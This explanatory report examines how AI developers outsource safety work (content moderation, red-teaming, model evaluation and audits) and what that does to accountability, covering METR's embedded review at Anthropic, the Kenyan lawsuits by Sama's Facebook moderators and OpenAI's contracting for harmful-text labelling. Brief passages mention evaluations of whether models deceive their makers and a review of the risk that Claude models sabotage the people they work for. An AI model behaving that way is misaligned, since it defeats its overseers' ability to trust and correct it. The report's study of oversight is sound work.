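# Outsourcing AI Safety Work to Outside Vendors and Its Effect on Accountability

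## What AI companies buy from outside, and what it means to be accountable

AI companies and online platforms do part of their safety work themselves and buy the rest. They pay outside organisations to take down harmful posts, to attack new models in search of weaknesses, to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and to check that the company keeps its own safety rules. A vendor is any outside organisation, including a non-profit, that does such work under an agreement. The client is the company whose system or practices the vendor works on, and it usually pays for the work. The relying parties are users, business customers, regulators, insurers and the wider public, who depend on the work but have no contract with the vendor or the client.

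Platforms have bought moderation for years, but buying checks on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, is newer. In the autumn of 2026, such checks became central to the developers' own proposals. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody had yet agreed what a rigorous audit of such a company involves. Huo (2026) found in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the field's science and independence.

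### Four kinds of work

Content moderation means judging whether posts, images or model outputs break a company's rules, and removing those that do. Companies buy it mostly from large outsourcing and consulting firms that can staff the work around the clock. Accenture, a consulting firm, supplied people to apply rules that Facebook wrote. In August 2021 Adam Satariano and Mike Isaac reported in The New York Times that Facebook's contracts with Accenture, for moderation and other services, were worth at least $500 million a year.

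Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. OpenAI runs a Red Teaming Network of outside experts. Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, told an October 2024 workshop that these experts look for new risks or stress-test a system, and that OpenAI turns what they find into new tests, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Specialist firms sell the same service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs as organisations that test whether a user can get a model to drop its safeguards. Bugcrowd, a security company, sells a related service, the bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and rewards those who report them.

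An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Specialist organisations, many of them non-profits, do most of this work outside government and tend to divide it by risk. For example, Apollo Research tests for deception, and SecureBio tests whether models can help with biological weapons. The best-known is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1 Codex-Max and, according to Brundage and colleagues, also projected how capable OpenAI's later models would become, using private information from OpenAI about its plans.

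An audit is an outside check of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, done for people who rely on them. An audit that ends in a pass and a certificate is usually called certification. Accountancy firms and certification bodies have long sold audits of ordinary information security, and some leading AI developers buy them. Audits of AI safety claims are rarer. A recent example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In August, Anthropic had published a report on the dangers of letting AI take over AI research. METR read a private version of it and other unpublished data from Anthropic, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, and it stated this disagreement in its public summary.

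### Working for the client and checking the client

These four kinds of work use different methods, but whom the vendor serves matters more for accountability. A moderator or a red-teamer does the client's own work, and the client sets the task, receives the result and decides what to do with it. If a red team finds ten flaws and the client repairs three, the red team has still delivered what the client bought. The client also pays an auditor, but the audit is meant for relying parties and has no value unless they can believe it.

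Red teaming and auditing differ in who is harmed when the vendor does a bad job. A careless red team harms the client, which paid to learn about its weaknesses and didn't. A flattering audit may suit the client but harm others who rely on it, such as an insurer that used it to price a policy or a hospital that used it to choose a model. Neither of them hired the auditor or can dismiss it. Commercial pressure therefore helps keep red teams honest, but it can push auditors to flatter their clients.

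Evaluation can fall on either side of this line. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divided outside assessors' work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the assessor examines the developer's own testing. The assessor re-runs selected tests, asks whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology, and traces the reasoning from results to a decision to release. In robustness work, the assessor chooses its own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer's own teams lack, and the Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity. Confirmation is close to an audit, while supplementation is clearly work for the client. Robustness testing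 could be either, depending on whether anyone outside the company can see the result.

All of this is called third-party assessment, so outsiders have difficulty knowing what a developer has bought. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. A reader who learns that "external experts" tested a model cannot tell whether those experts were checking the company or helping it.

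A vendor's name doesn't show whether it is working for an AI company or auditing it, because one vendor may do both. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a programme of red-teaming, evaluation, safeguard testing and alignment assessment (testing whether a model behaves as its makers intend). Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Finding holes in a safeguard so that Anthropic can close them is work for Anthropic, while telling the public whether Anthropic keeps its commitments is an audit. Companies have a good reason to combine the two jobs, since both need the same scarce knowledge of how the models behave and how tests go wrong. But a vendor who has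 advised on a safeguard and later vouches for it is judging its own work.

### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which can mean little more than good conduct. A forum may be a court, a parliament, a professional body or a single superior, and the consequences may be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. The definition is useful because a company can meet some parts of it without the others. It may explain itself at length to people who have no means of questioning it, or submit to a judgement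 that has no consequences for it.

The contract between a platform and its content moderation vendor has every element of an accountability relationship. The vendor is the actor, and the platform is the forum, which can demand figures, judge the error rate and end the deal. A user whose post is removed has no role in that relationship and can complain only to the platform, whose own staff did not make the decision.

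METR's outside assessment at Anthropic in October 2026 is a harder and more instructive case. METR wanted to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI that improves AI could advance faster than the company's precautions. Anthropic is the actor, and the forum is first METR and then, through its published findings, the relying parties.

Anthropic gave METR a much fuller explanation than it gave the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings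 depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. People relying on the assessment received a conclusion and an outline of what was missing, but they could not retrace the reasoning. This was a significant loss because, by METR's own account, much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

METR did pass judgement, but it can impose almost no consequences. It cannot fine Anthropic, stop a training run or withdraw a licence. It can publish its findings, and customers, investors or a regulator with the necessary powers may then act on them. Anthropic also has some power over METR. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to reach its future models, which may press them to soften their findings. In Bovens's scheme the forum can impose consequences on the actor, but here that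 power lies at least partly with the actor. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes, which removes one means of pressure, but Anthropic still chooses which evaluators to let in.

METR is also an actor in its own right, and it is not obvious who its forum is. Anthropic can replace METR with another evaluator, but the public, which is harmed if METR is wrong, cannot. Brundage and colleagues recommended a body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees company accountants in the United States. That role was also unfilled in January 2026.

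When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it wrote that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability, but help to make it more verifiable", and that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. On Bovens's account, the claim is fair as far as explanation goes, because an outsider working inside the company can test what the company says about itself. But an evaluator's presence does not create consequences for the company.

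### Who does the work, and how many of them there are

Very few people do this work on frontier models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated safety evaluation probably had no more than a few hundred full-time staff, not counting moderators and conventional security auditors, who work in far larger fields. They estimated that METR had about 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and does not sell its services, reported £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo combined. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially less money and fewer staff.

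These figures are approximate and drawn from public information, and the people who compiled them have an interest in the result. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had just founded AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing standards (Fortune, 2026). His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and the testing company UL Solutions. A low count supports their case for spending more on the field. But the shortage is probably real, because buyers report it as well as sellers. The Frontier Model Forum had written five months earlier that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

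Some of the evaluators have formed a network, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets shared standards for outside evaluation. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, founded and chairs it. The forum began in December 2025 with eight members: Transluce, METR, AVERI, SecureBio, the research institute RAND, a Princeton University group known as HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. That month it issued its first standard, AEF-1, a checklist of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It had twelve members by late November 2026, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* by Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic who considers many of them too close to the industry. The forum is not a regulator and relies on persuasion. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter that more than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders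 had signed when it appeared, urges every frontier developer to take in several evaluation organisations with different expertise. It describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside scrutiny.

The money on offer grew abruptly in the same month, when Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Reuters combined the two sums in its headline, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, that would be $400 million a year, several times the British institute's budget. But the figure is a forecast by the buyer and the seller of the service. It covers building capacity and doesn't show the price of an evaluation or the number of evaluators.

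The METR team to which Anthropic began giving employee-like access in October has six people, Boero reported. That would be somewhere between an eighth and more than a quarter of METR's January staff, working for one client. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs to mirror the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. By that standard, six people can examine only a small part of a frontier developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and Accenture alongside METR and mentions early talks with others. It also says the company has signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research is moving towards embedded work too, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for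 meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late to catch failures that arise during development. The argument has merit, but Apollo stands to gain from it and also markets its own product, Watcher.

### Expertise, responsibility and pay

Outsourcing can spread expertise, but it can also dilute responsibility. A vendor that works with several developers can apply what it learns at one to the next, and an outsider may question an assumption that everyone inside the company shares. However, each additional organisation is another party that can say someone else was responsible for the decisive step. Brundage and colleagues list "accountability dilution" among the hazards of audits that several organisations carry out together, even though they favour a much larger auditing industry. The effect on accountability depends largely on whether the client keeps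 enough knowledge of its own to understand what the vendor tells it, and on whether anyone can make the client act.

Vendors are paid by the companies that hire them, which is a separate problem that would remain even if every vendor were expert and every contract clear. Anthropic concedes this problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that when the company announced its payments to Accenture, it also called pooled or government funding a better arrangement. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers and an industry levy as other possible sources of money, but don't recommend any alternative because evidence on how well they work is limited.

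## Outsourced content moderation and who answers for it

Content moderation is a much older and larger business than testing AI models. Researchers have been interviewing moderators since 2010, and courts have begun to rule on whether a client can deny responsibility for them. Much of the evidence comes from Nairobi. Sama, a San Francisco company, supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from there until it gave up the business in 2023 (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*).

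### From the rule to the appeal

Moderators suing Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, have given sworn statements about how the work was run. Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), an interim ruling, summarises the statements at length. They are one side's evidence and no court has tested them at trial, but few accounts of the job are as detailed.

Suppose someone posts a video of a killing with a caption in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. Meta has already written the rule on graphic violence, and neither the vendor nor the moderator can change it. If the rule is bad, it harms users and the people in the video. The rule already leaves out some knowledge, because a rule that thousands of people must apply in the same way can take little account of what a phrase means in one region during one war.

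The platform and the vendor agree on the volume and accuracy of the vendor's work in a contract that users never see. One moderator who joined Sama in 2019 stated that Meta controlled the number of moderators, their pay, the training materials and the review software. She had to handle between 500 and 1,000 items a day, at an average of 60 seconds or less. For videos, she was told to watch the first 15 seconds and the last 15. In an eight-hour day, 500 items leave about 58 seconds for each and 1,000 leave about 29, which is less than the 30 seconds of video she was told to watch. Many posts are not videos and take only a moment, but at that pace, spending longer on a hard case leaves less time for the others. Whoever sets the pace therefore has some influence on the error rate, though the statistics will list the errors as the moderator's.

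Sama hired and supervised the moderators. The same moderator said she had answered an advertisement for Amharic-speaking call centre agents and learned only in training that she would be judging online content. Sama also set her shifts. By her account, she got a single week of day work after telling her team leader in 2019 that she was taking sleeping pills, and little changed after a psychiatrist diagnosed insomnia in 2021 and recommended day shifts. Others said the counsellors were not psychiatrists or psychologists and listened for 30 to 45 minutes. A non-disclosure agreement kept the workers from discussing the work with anyone, including their families, which limited their freedom to report problems even though they saw most of them.

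The moderator can only leave the post up or take it down. If she hesitated because the caption could have been a threat or a lament, nobody further up the chain is likely to find out.

The platform then checks a sample. In February 2019 Casey Newton described the procedure in The Verge, based on interviews with moderators at a site in Phoenix, Arizona, that the outsourcing firm Cognizant ran for Facebook. A moderator there made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random, a second Cognizant employee reviewed them, and Facebook's own staff rechecked some of those reviews. The target was 95% accuracy. This is a reasonable way to judge a vendor, because a thousand moderators yield more than 50,000 sampled decisions a week, but the sample is too small to judge one person well. With a sample of 55, a moderator who is right 97% of the time would still score below 95%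 in nearly one week out of four by chance alone. The score also measures only whether the moderator and the checker agree, so a decision counts as correct even if both misread the same slang. This is a serious weakness when both learned the rule from the same training slides.

Users' appeals go back to the platform, so it hears complaints about a system it designed. The vendor learns of them only if the platform passes them on. Meta also funds an Oversight Board of outside experts, whose decisions on individual posts bind the company, but the board hears only a tiny share of the appeals it receives.

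Moderation can fail people who have posted nothing and so have nothing to appeal. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the case of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. During the Tigray war, a viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and alleged links with the Tigray People's Liberation Front. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post inciting people against him, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan civil society group are suing Meta over how its algorithms spread such posts. The High Court of Kenya has accepted jurisdiction (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2025), and the case was due back there on 12 November 2026. The petitioners have yet to prove that Meta is liable, but the case shows that a moderation mistake can harm people far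 removed from anyone who has a say in the contract.

### What researchers found at the moderation sites

Sarah T. Roberts, an information scholar, began interviewing moderators in 2010, when platforms hardly acknowledged that the job existed. Her book *Behind the Screen* (2019) draws on interviews with workers from Silicon Valley to Manila. She found people doing the same job inside platforms, in small specialist agencies, in call centres, and on websites that pay by the task. At a company she calls MegaTech, moderators worked on site but were employed temporarily through a contractor. The interviews are good evidence of how the work feels and how companies keep it out of sight, but not of how common any of this is, because she relied on the few people willing to talk despite their non-disclosure agreements.

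Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business reported the number of moderators at the largest platforms in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), drawing on interviews and the companies' own figures. About 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, and outside vendors employed the overwhelming majority of them. YouTube and Google had about 10,000 moderators and Twitter had 1,500. Barrett also roughly estimated that Facebook's reviewers made about 300,000 mistakes a day. Users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had conceded that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. The estimate assumes that this error rate holds across everything flagged.

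In a 2022 chapter, *Moderating in Obscurity*, Sana Ahmad and Martin Krzywdzinski studied content moderation in India as a supply chain like those in manufacturing. Platforms could hold suppliers to detailed standards from a distance, much as a clothing brand does with a factory. In 2019, moderators at the outsourcing firm Genpact in Hyderabad told Reuters that they were expected to review about 2,000 posts per shift, or roughly four a minute.

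The African evidence comes mainly from journalists and lawsuits. In February 2022 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that some of Sama's moderators in Nairobi took home as little as $1.50 an hour. AP later reported their pay as $414 a month. In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports on 144 of them. A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital had diagnosed all 144 with post-traumatic stress disorder and rated about four in five cases severe or extremely severe. The figures are alarming, even allowing for the patients having been involved in a lawsuit as claimants and having volunteered for assessment.

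This research establishes that content moderation can injure people and that vendors' employees do most of it. None of the studies compares vendor staff with a platform's own employees doing the same job. It is plausible that outsourcing makes the injuries or the errors worse, but nobody has measured this properly.

### The case for using vendors

Platforms' best argument for outsourcing moderation is that it lets them add reviewers quickly. In May 2017, after users had broadcast killings live on Facebook, Zuckerberg announced that the company would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it had. Three years later there were 15,000. Call-centre firms already had the buildings, recruiters and shift managers to grow at that rate, and Facebook did not. This is a reason to use contractors for a temporary surge, but by 2020 the surge had lasted three years. Barrett accepted that the need for speed explained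 how outsourcing began but thought it a poor reason to continue, and urged Facebook to employ its moderators directly and double their number.

Facebook said in 2018 that using both employees and vendors let it cover every time zone and more than 50 languages. The Nairobi office partly supports this, because Sama recruited speakers of Amharic and Tigrinya whom Meta would have struggled to find in California or Dublin. But Barrett found that platforms had given too little attention to countries outside the West where online hatred had fed real violence. That kind of shortage begins with the client, because a vendor supplies the languages the client orders, in the numbers the client will pay for.

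Vendors also claim to be better at managing this kind of work. They offer counselling, and Sama promised a further year of "wellness" support to the moderators it dismissed in 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* quotes Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, as arguing that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". The wage argument has some economic force, but it has no bearing on whether an employer told recruits what the job was. Despite the claim of better management, two specialist vendors have quit content moderation. Cognizant left after press reports on its American sites, and when Sama followed, Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* concluded that nobody had a good answer to the workers' suffering.

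Roberts and others suspect that clients also have a less respectable motive, since distance from the workers gives them deniability. Experiments on delegation lend this some support, because people often blame a person less for harm done through an intermediary. Even so, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators, most of whom had been employed by vendors. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement did not decide who counts as the employer of outsourced moderators, a question that went to court in Kenya.

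### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama recruited in 2019, filed one of the two main lawsuits on 10 May 2022. He alleged forced labour, human trafficking through misleading job advertisements, and union busting, since Sama had dismissed him soon after he tried to organise his colleagues. Sama denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for bullying and coercing other workers. Meta's lawyers asked the court to remove the company from the case, arguing that it "was not and has never been his employer" and that a Kenyan court could not try a company that was not registered in Kenya.

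On 6 February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri rejected the jurisdictional argument, holding that it would be premature to strike out the case. The ruling was a defeat for Meta, as JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reported, but the judge decided only that Motaung could go on suing. He also barred Motaung from arguing the suit "in other forums", according to Nation's *Facebook parent company Meta loses bid to terminate case in Kenya*.

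The other lawsuit arose from the end of Sama's contract with Meta. On 10 January 2023 Sama called its moderators to a meeting. According to one of them, managers said there that Meta had refused to renew the contract, but Sama then wrote in her redundancy notice that it had decided not to renew so that it could concentrate on labelling images for AI. Dismissed workers would blame a different company depending on which explanation they believed. Meta moved the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg firm. The moderators alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, and that both companies were punishing them for organising. They sued all three companies in March. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi temporarily blocked the dismissals and let the moderators serve papers on Meta in the United States. In April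 he ruled that his court had jurisdiction.

On 2 June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and that Sama was closer to its agent. According to DW, he reasoned that the moderators used Meta's technology and worked to Meta's measures of accuracy. He based his decision on who controlled the work rather than who was named in the employment contract. Motaung's lawyers had made a similar argument in the earlier suit, pointing out that Meta's software tracked the moderators' screen time. The judge ordered proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of counselling. He also told government ministries that had not appeared in court to review the law on digital work, as Mc Laughlin (2023) noted in *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*.

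Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) called the decision probably the first of its kind in the world. Foxglove is a British campaign group that supports the claimants, and its headline considerably overstated the ruling's legal effect. The moderators had asked for temporary orders to protect them until a trial. The judge relied on sworn statements, with no cross-examined witnesses, and awarded no damages. The official law reports also mark his ruling as later reviewed by another court. He was deciding who appeared to be the employer at an early stage of the case, and the trial judge may reach a different conclusion.

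Even the temporary orders proved hard to enforce. Meta and the moderators tried mediation in August 2023, but the talks collapsed in October. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for failing to pay wages as ordered, and Justice Nderi refused on 7 December. He found that Meta had not breached the order "deliberately and contemptuously" (Reuters, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*, 2023) and that the companies had done what they thought was lawful. The ruling did not clear Meta of the underlying claims, which the judge said should have priority for a full hearing.

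Instead the parties spent most of another year on jurisdiction. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases. By then some 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, AP reported. The lower court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed without setting a new date, which frustrated the claimants, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April, in another step towards trial, it ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Four and a half years after Motaung filed, the courts had settled where the claimants may sue but had not decided whether anyone owes them anything.

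*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November that Sama, one of the defendants, is winding down and selling its assets, and that a letter to creditors gives lawsuits as a reason. Another 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings from Meta and Sama (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). If the courts finally hold that Sama alone was the employer, all of these claimants may win a judgment against a company with little left to pay it. This makes the interim finding against Meta the most valuable thing the moderators have. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, complained in November that outsourcing leaves workers chasing a contractor while the company that benefits stands back (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*), and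 Sama's liquidation has made that complaint much more concrete.

### Layoffs and automation in 2025 and 2026

Roberts and Barrett studied the industry while it was still growing. Since then, the largest clients have been cutting or moving the work. In 2025 the Canadian firm Telus dismissed 2,062 people in Barcelona when its moderation contract with Meta ended. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller one, FIST, went to court in September 2026 to have the dismissals cancelled. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reported that FIST had sued Meta along with Telus. The union called the layoffs retaliation because more than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. As in Nairobi, workers who had complained lost their jobs when the client ended a contract. This doesn't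 prove retaliation in either place, and retaliation would be hard to prove because a client needs no reason to let a contract lapse.

AI systems account for some of the decline, though it is hard to say how much. TikTok put hundreds of British trust and safety jobs at risk in August 2025, and said that automation already made more than 85% of its removals. It also planned to move some of the work to other European offices and to outside vendors, so software and outsourcing were both replacing its employees. Meta had decided in January 2025 to police less serious violations less actively, which reduces the need for moderators of any kind. Some of the reported job losses were also outside moderation. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after it lost a Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). But it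 had stopped moderating three years earlier and was by then a data-labelling firm.

When Facebook sent its moderators home at the start of the pandemic in 2020, it relied more heavily on software. In the following quarter, it acted on roughly half as many posts about suicide and self-harm and could offer fewer appeals. Today's models are far better at reading a post in context than that software was, so the episode is weak evidence about their accuracy, but it is better evidence about appeals. A platform that replaces a vendor with its own model can hardly claim that somebody else made the decision. But a user who wants a person to review that decision still needs the platform to employ one or pay a vendor that does.

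### Labelling harmful text for OpenAI

The same company in Nairobi also helped make ChatGPT safe to release. OpenAI's early models had learned from text scraped from the internet and could reproduce the violence, hate speech and sexual abuse in it. OpenAI wanted a second model to detect such material so that it could be filtered out of ChatGPT's answers and training data. That model had to learn from examples labelled by people, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of them describing child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. About three dozen workers read and sorted them.

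Perrigo revealed the arrangement in TIME in January 2023. The contracts were worth about $200,000 and paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that the higher figure also had to cover its premises, managers and quality checkers. Workers said they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Meta has argued in court in Kenya for the same division of responsibility, but a judge might see the two cases differently because Meta's own software measured its moderators' work, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's did.

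In February 2022 Sama collected 1,400 images for OpenAI, including some that are illegal to possess in the United States. Sama said that OpenAI had sent additional instructions after the work began. OpenAI said that it had never wanted illegal material and blamed a miscommunication. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI over the images, eight months early. The two companies had a written contract and communicated regularly, but still disagreed afterwards about who had asked for what.

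Labelling of this kind is content moderation used to build a filter. A labeller's mistake could affect millions of later conversations, whereas a moderator's affects one post. It is also much harder to trace, because a user who runs into the filter cannot learn that a worker in Nairobi put a passage in the wrong category.

### From moderators to model evaluators

People who test frontier models have far more bargaining power than people who moderate posts. Meta could replace Sama's workforce with Majorel's within weeks. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, more than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed a union in Nairobi in May 2023, but a union has little leverage when the client can take the contract elsewhere. Sama's moderators had also signed away the right to discuss their work, even in private. Evaluators of frontier models are scarce,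 and developers compete for them. METR used that leverage to secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its findings.

The tasks differ just as much. A moderator repeatedly applies someone else's rule, so the client can score the work by rechecking a sample. When an evaluator tests whether a model would deceive its makers, neither the evaluator nor the client has correct answers to check against. This leaves a good evaluator free to follow an unexpected result, but it also makes it hard for the developer to tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, and harder still for the public. The Kenyan experience of low pay and impossible quotas is therefore a poor guide to what will go wrong at METR or Apollo Research, but a good one to the lower-paid end of AI safety work, where people label harmful outputs or type abusive prompts all day to see what a model will do.

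Other features of the moderation chain depend on who holds the contract, and these carry over to AI evaluation. The client decides what can be disclosed, whether through a moderator's non-disclosure agreement or redactions to an evaluator's report. The client can also end the contract without giving a reason. Evaluators are protected from this while they are scarce, but the billions now going into evaluation capacity may change that. People outside the contract have no more right to question an evaluator than Meareg Amare's family had to question a moderation vendor. Outside auditors now examine the largest platforms every year under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but users still cannot hold the vendor to account.

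Justice Ongaya's test of control is harder to transfer to AI evaluators because he used it to decide who owed the moderators wages and medical care. He asked whose tools they used and whose measures they worked to. An evaluator who works inside a developer, on its computers and with an employee's access, might seem to fit that description, but making the developer liable to the public for a danger the evaluator missed would take a different argument. The kind of control that made Meta look like an employer would also be a reason to doubt an evaluator's findings.

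## How an outside evaluation or red-team engagement works

A developer can shape an outside evaluation without altering its results. It chooses the evaluator, the question, the model version and how many days the testing lasts, and it usually reads the report first. Most of these choices have ordinary practical reasons, but any of them can limit what the evaluator finds or what the public learns, so readers need to know about them before giving the result much weight.

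### Choosing the vendor and setting the scope

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors the companies select. This is slightly overstated, because the British and American government institutes also test models before release, though they too depend on the developer for early access. A developer's choice of vendor also partly determines what the tests will find, even if nobody intends this. A developer that hires only SecureBio will learn about biological risk but not whether its model deceives people. Some subjects have no vendor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

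The developer and the vendor then agree on what the vendor will examine. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's outside assessments into independent evaluation, methodology review, and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, the vendor runs its own tests and reaches its own conclusion about a capability. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, SecureBio tested it on practical virology, and METR estimated its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. The vendor has the most freedom in this kind of work, though OpenAI still decides which risks to ask about.

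In a methodology review, outsiders examine tests that the developer has run. OpenAI used this method for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published so that anyone could download and retrain it. OpenAI tried to retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks, as an attacker might, and measured how dangerous it became. It asked outside assessors to criticise the procedure because few of them had the equipment to repeat it. Their advice changed the final experiment, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. Few clients explain their response to a vendor in such detail. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the tests run.

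Expert probing is closer to consultation. OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer every request, however harmful. The experts then rated how much its answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. They could notice a useful detail that a standard test would miss, but their ratings were guesses about what a novice could do with the answers. The experts supplied only part of the evidence, and OpenAI drew the overall conclusion.

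METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk shows how far an outside check of a company's own analysis can go. The report assessed the risk that a model, in this case Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, might deliberately undermine the people or organisations it works for. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. METR also read an unredacted version of a relevant safety document. This let it say publicly whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable, which an evaluator with access only to the finished model could not have done.

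METR judged an argument that Anthropic had framed, largely on evidence that Anthropic had gathered. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work a holistic review and lists faults it can expose, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or underestimating attackers' capabilities. It also warns that documents describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it works under stress.

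### What the vendor signs

Developers rarely publish their contracts with evaluators, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing excerpts from its own in November 2025. The excerpts define "Confidential Information" to include what the company tells the vendor, the vendor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. Unless an exception applies, the vendor therefore needs permission to reveal its findings or its terms of work. For example, a vendor that thought a two-week testing limit was too short could breach the agreement just by disclosing the limit.

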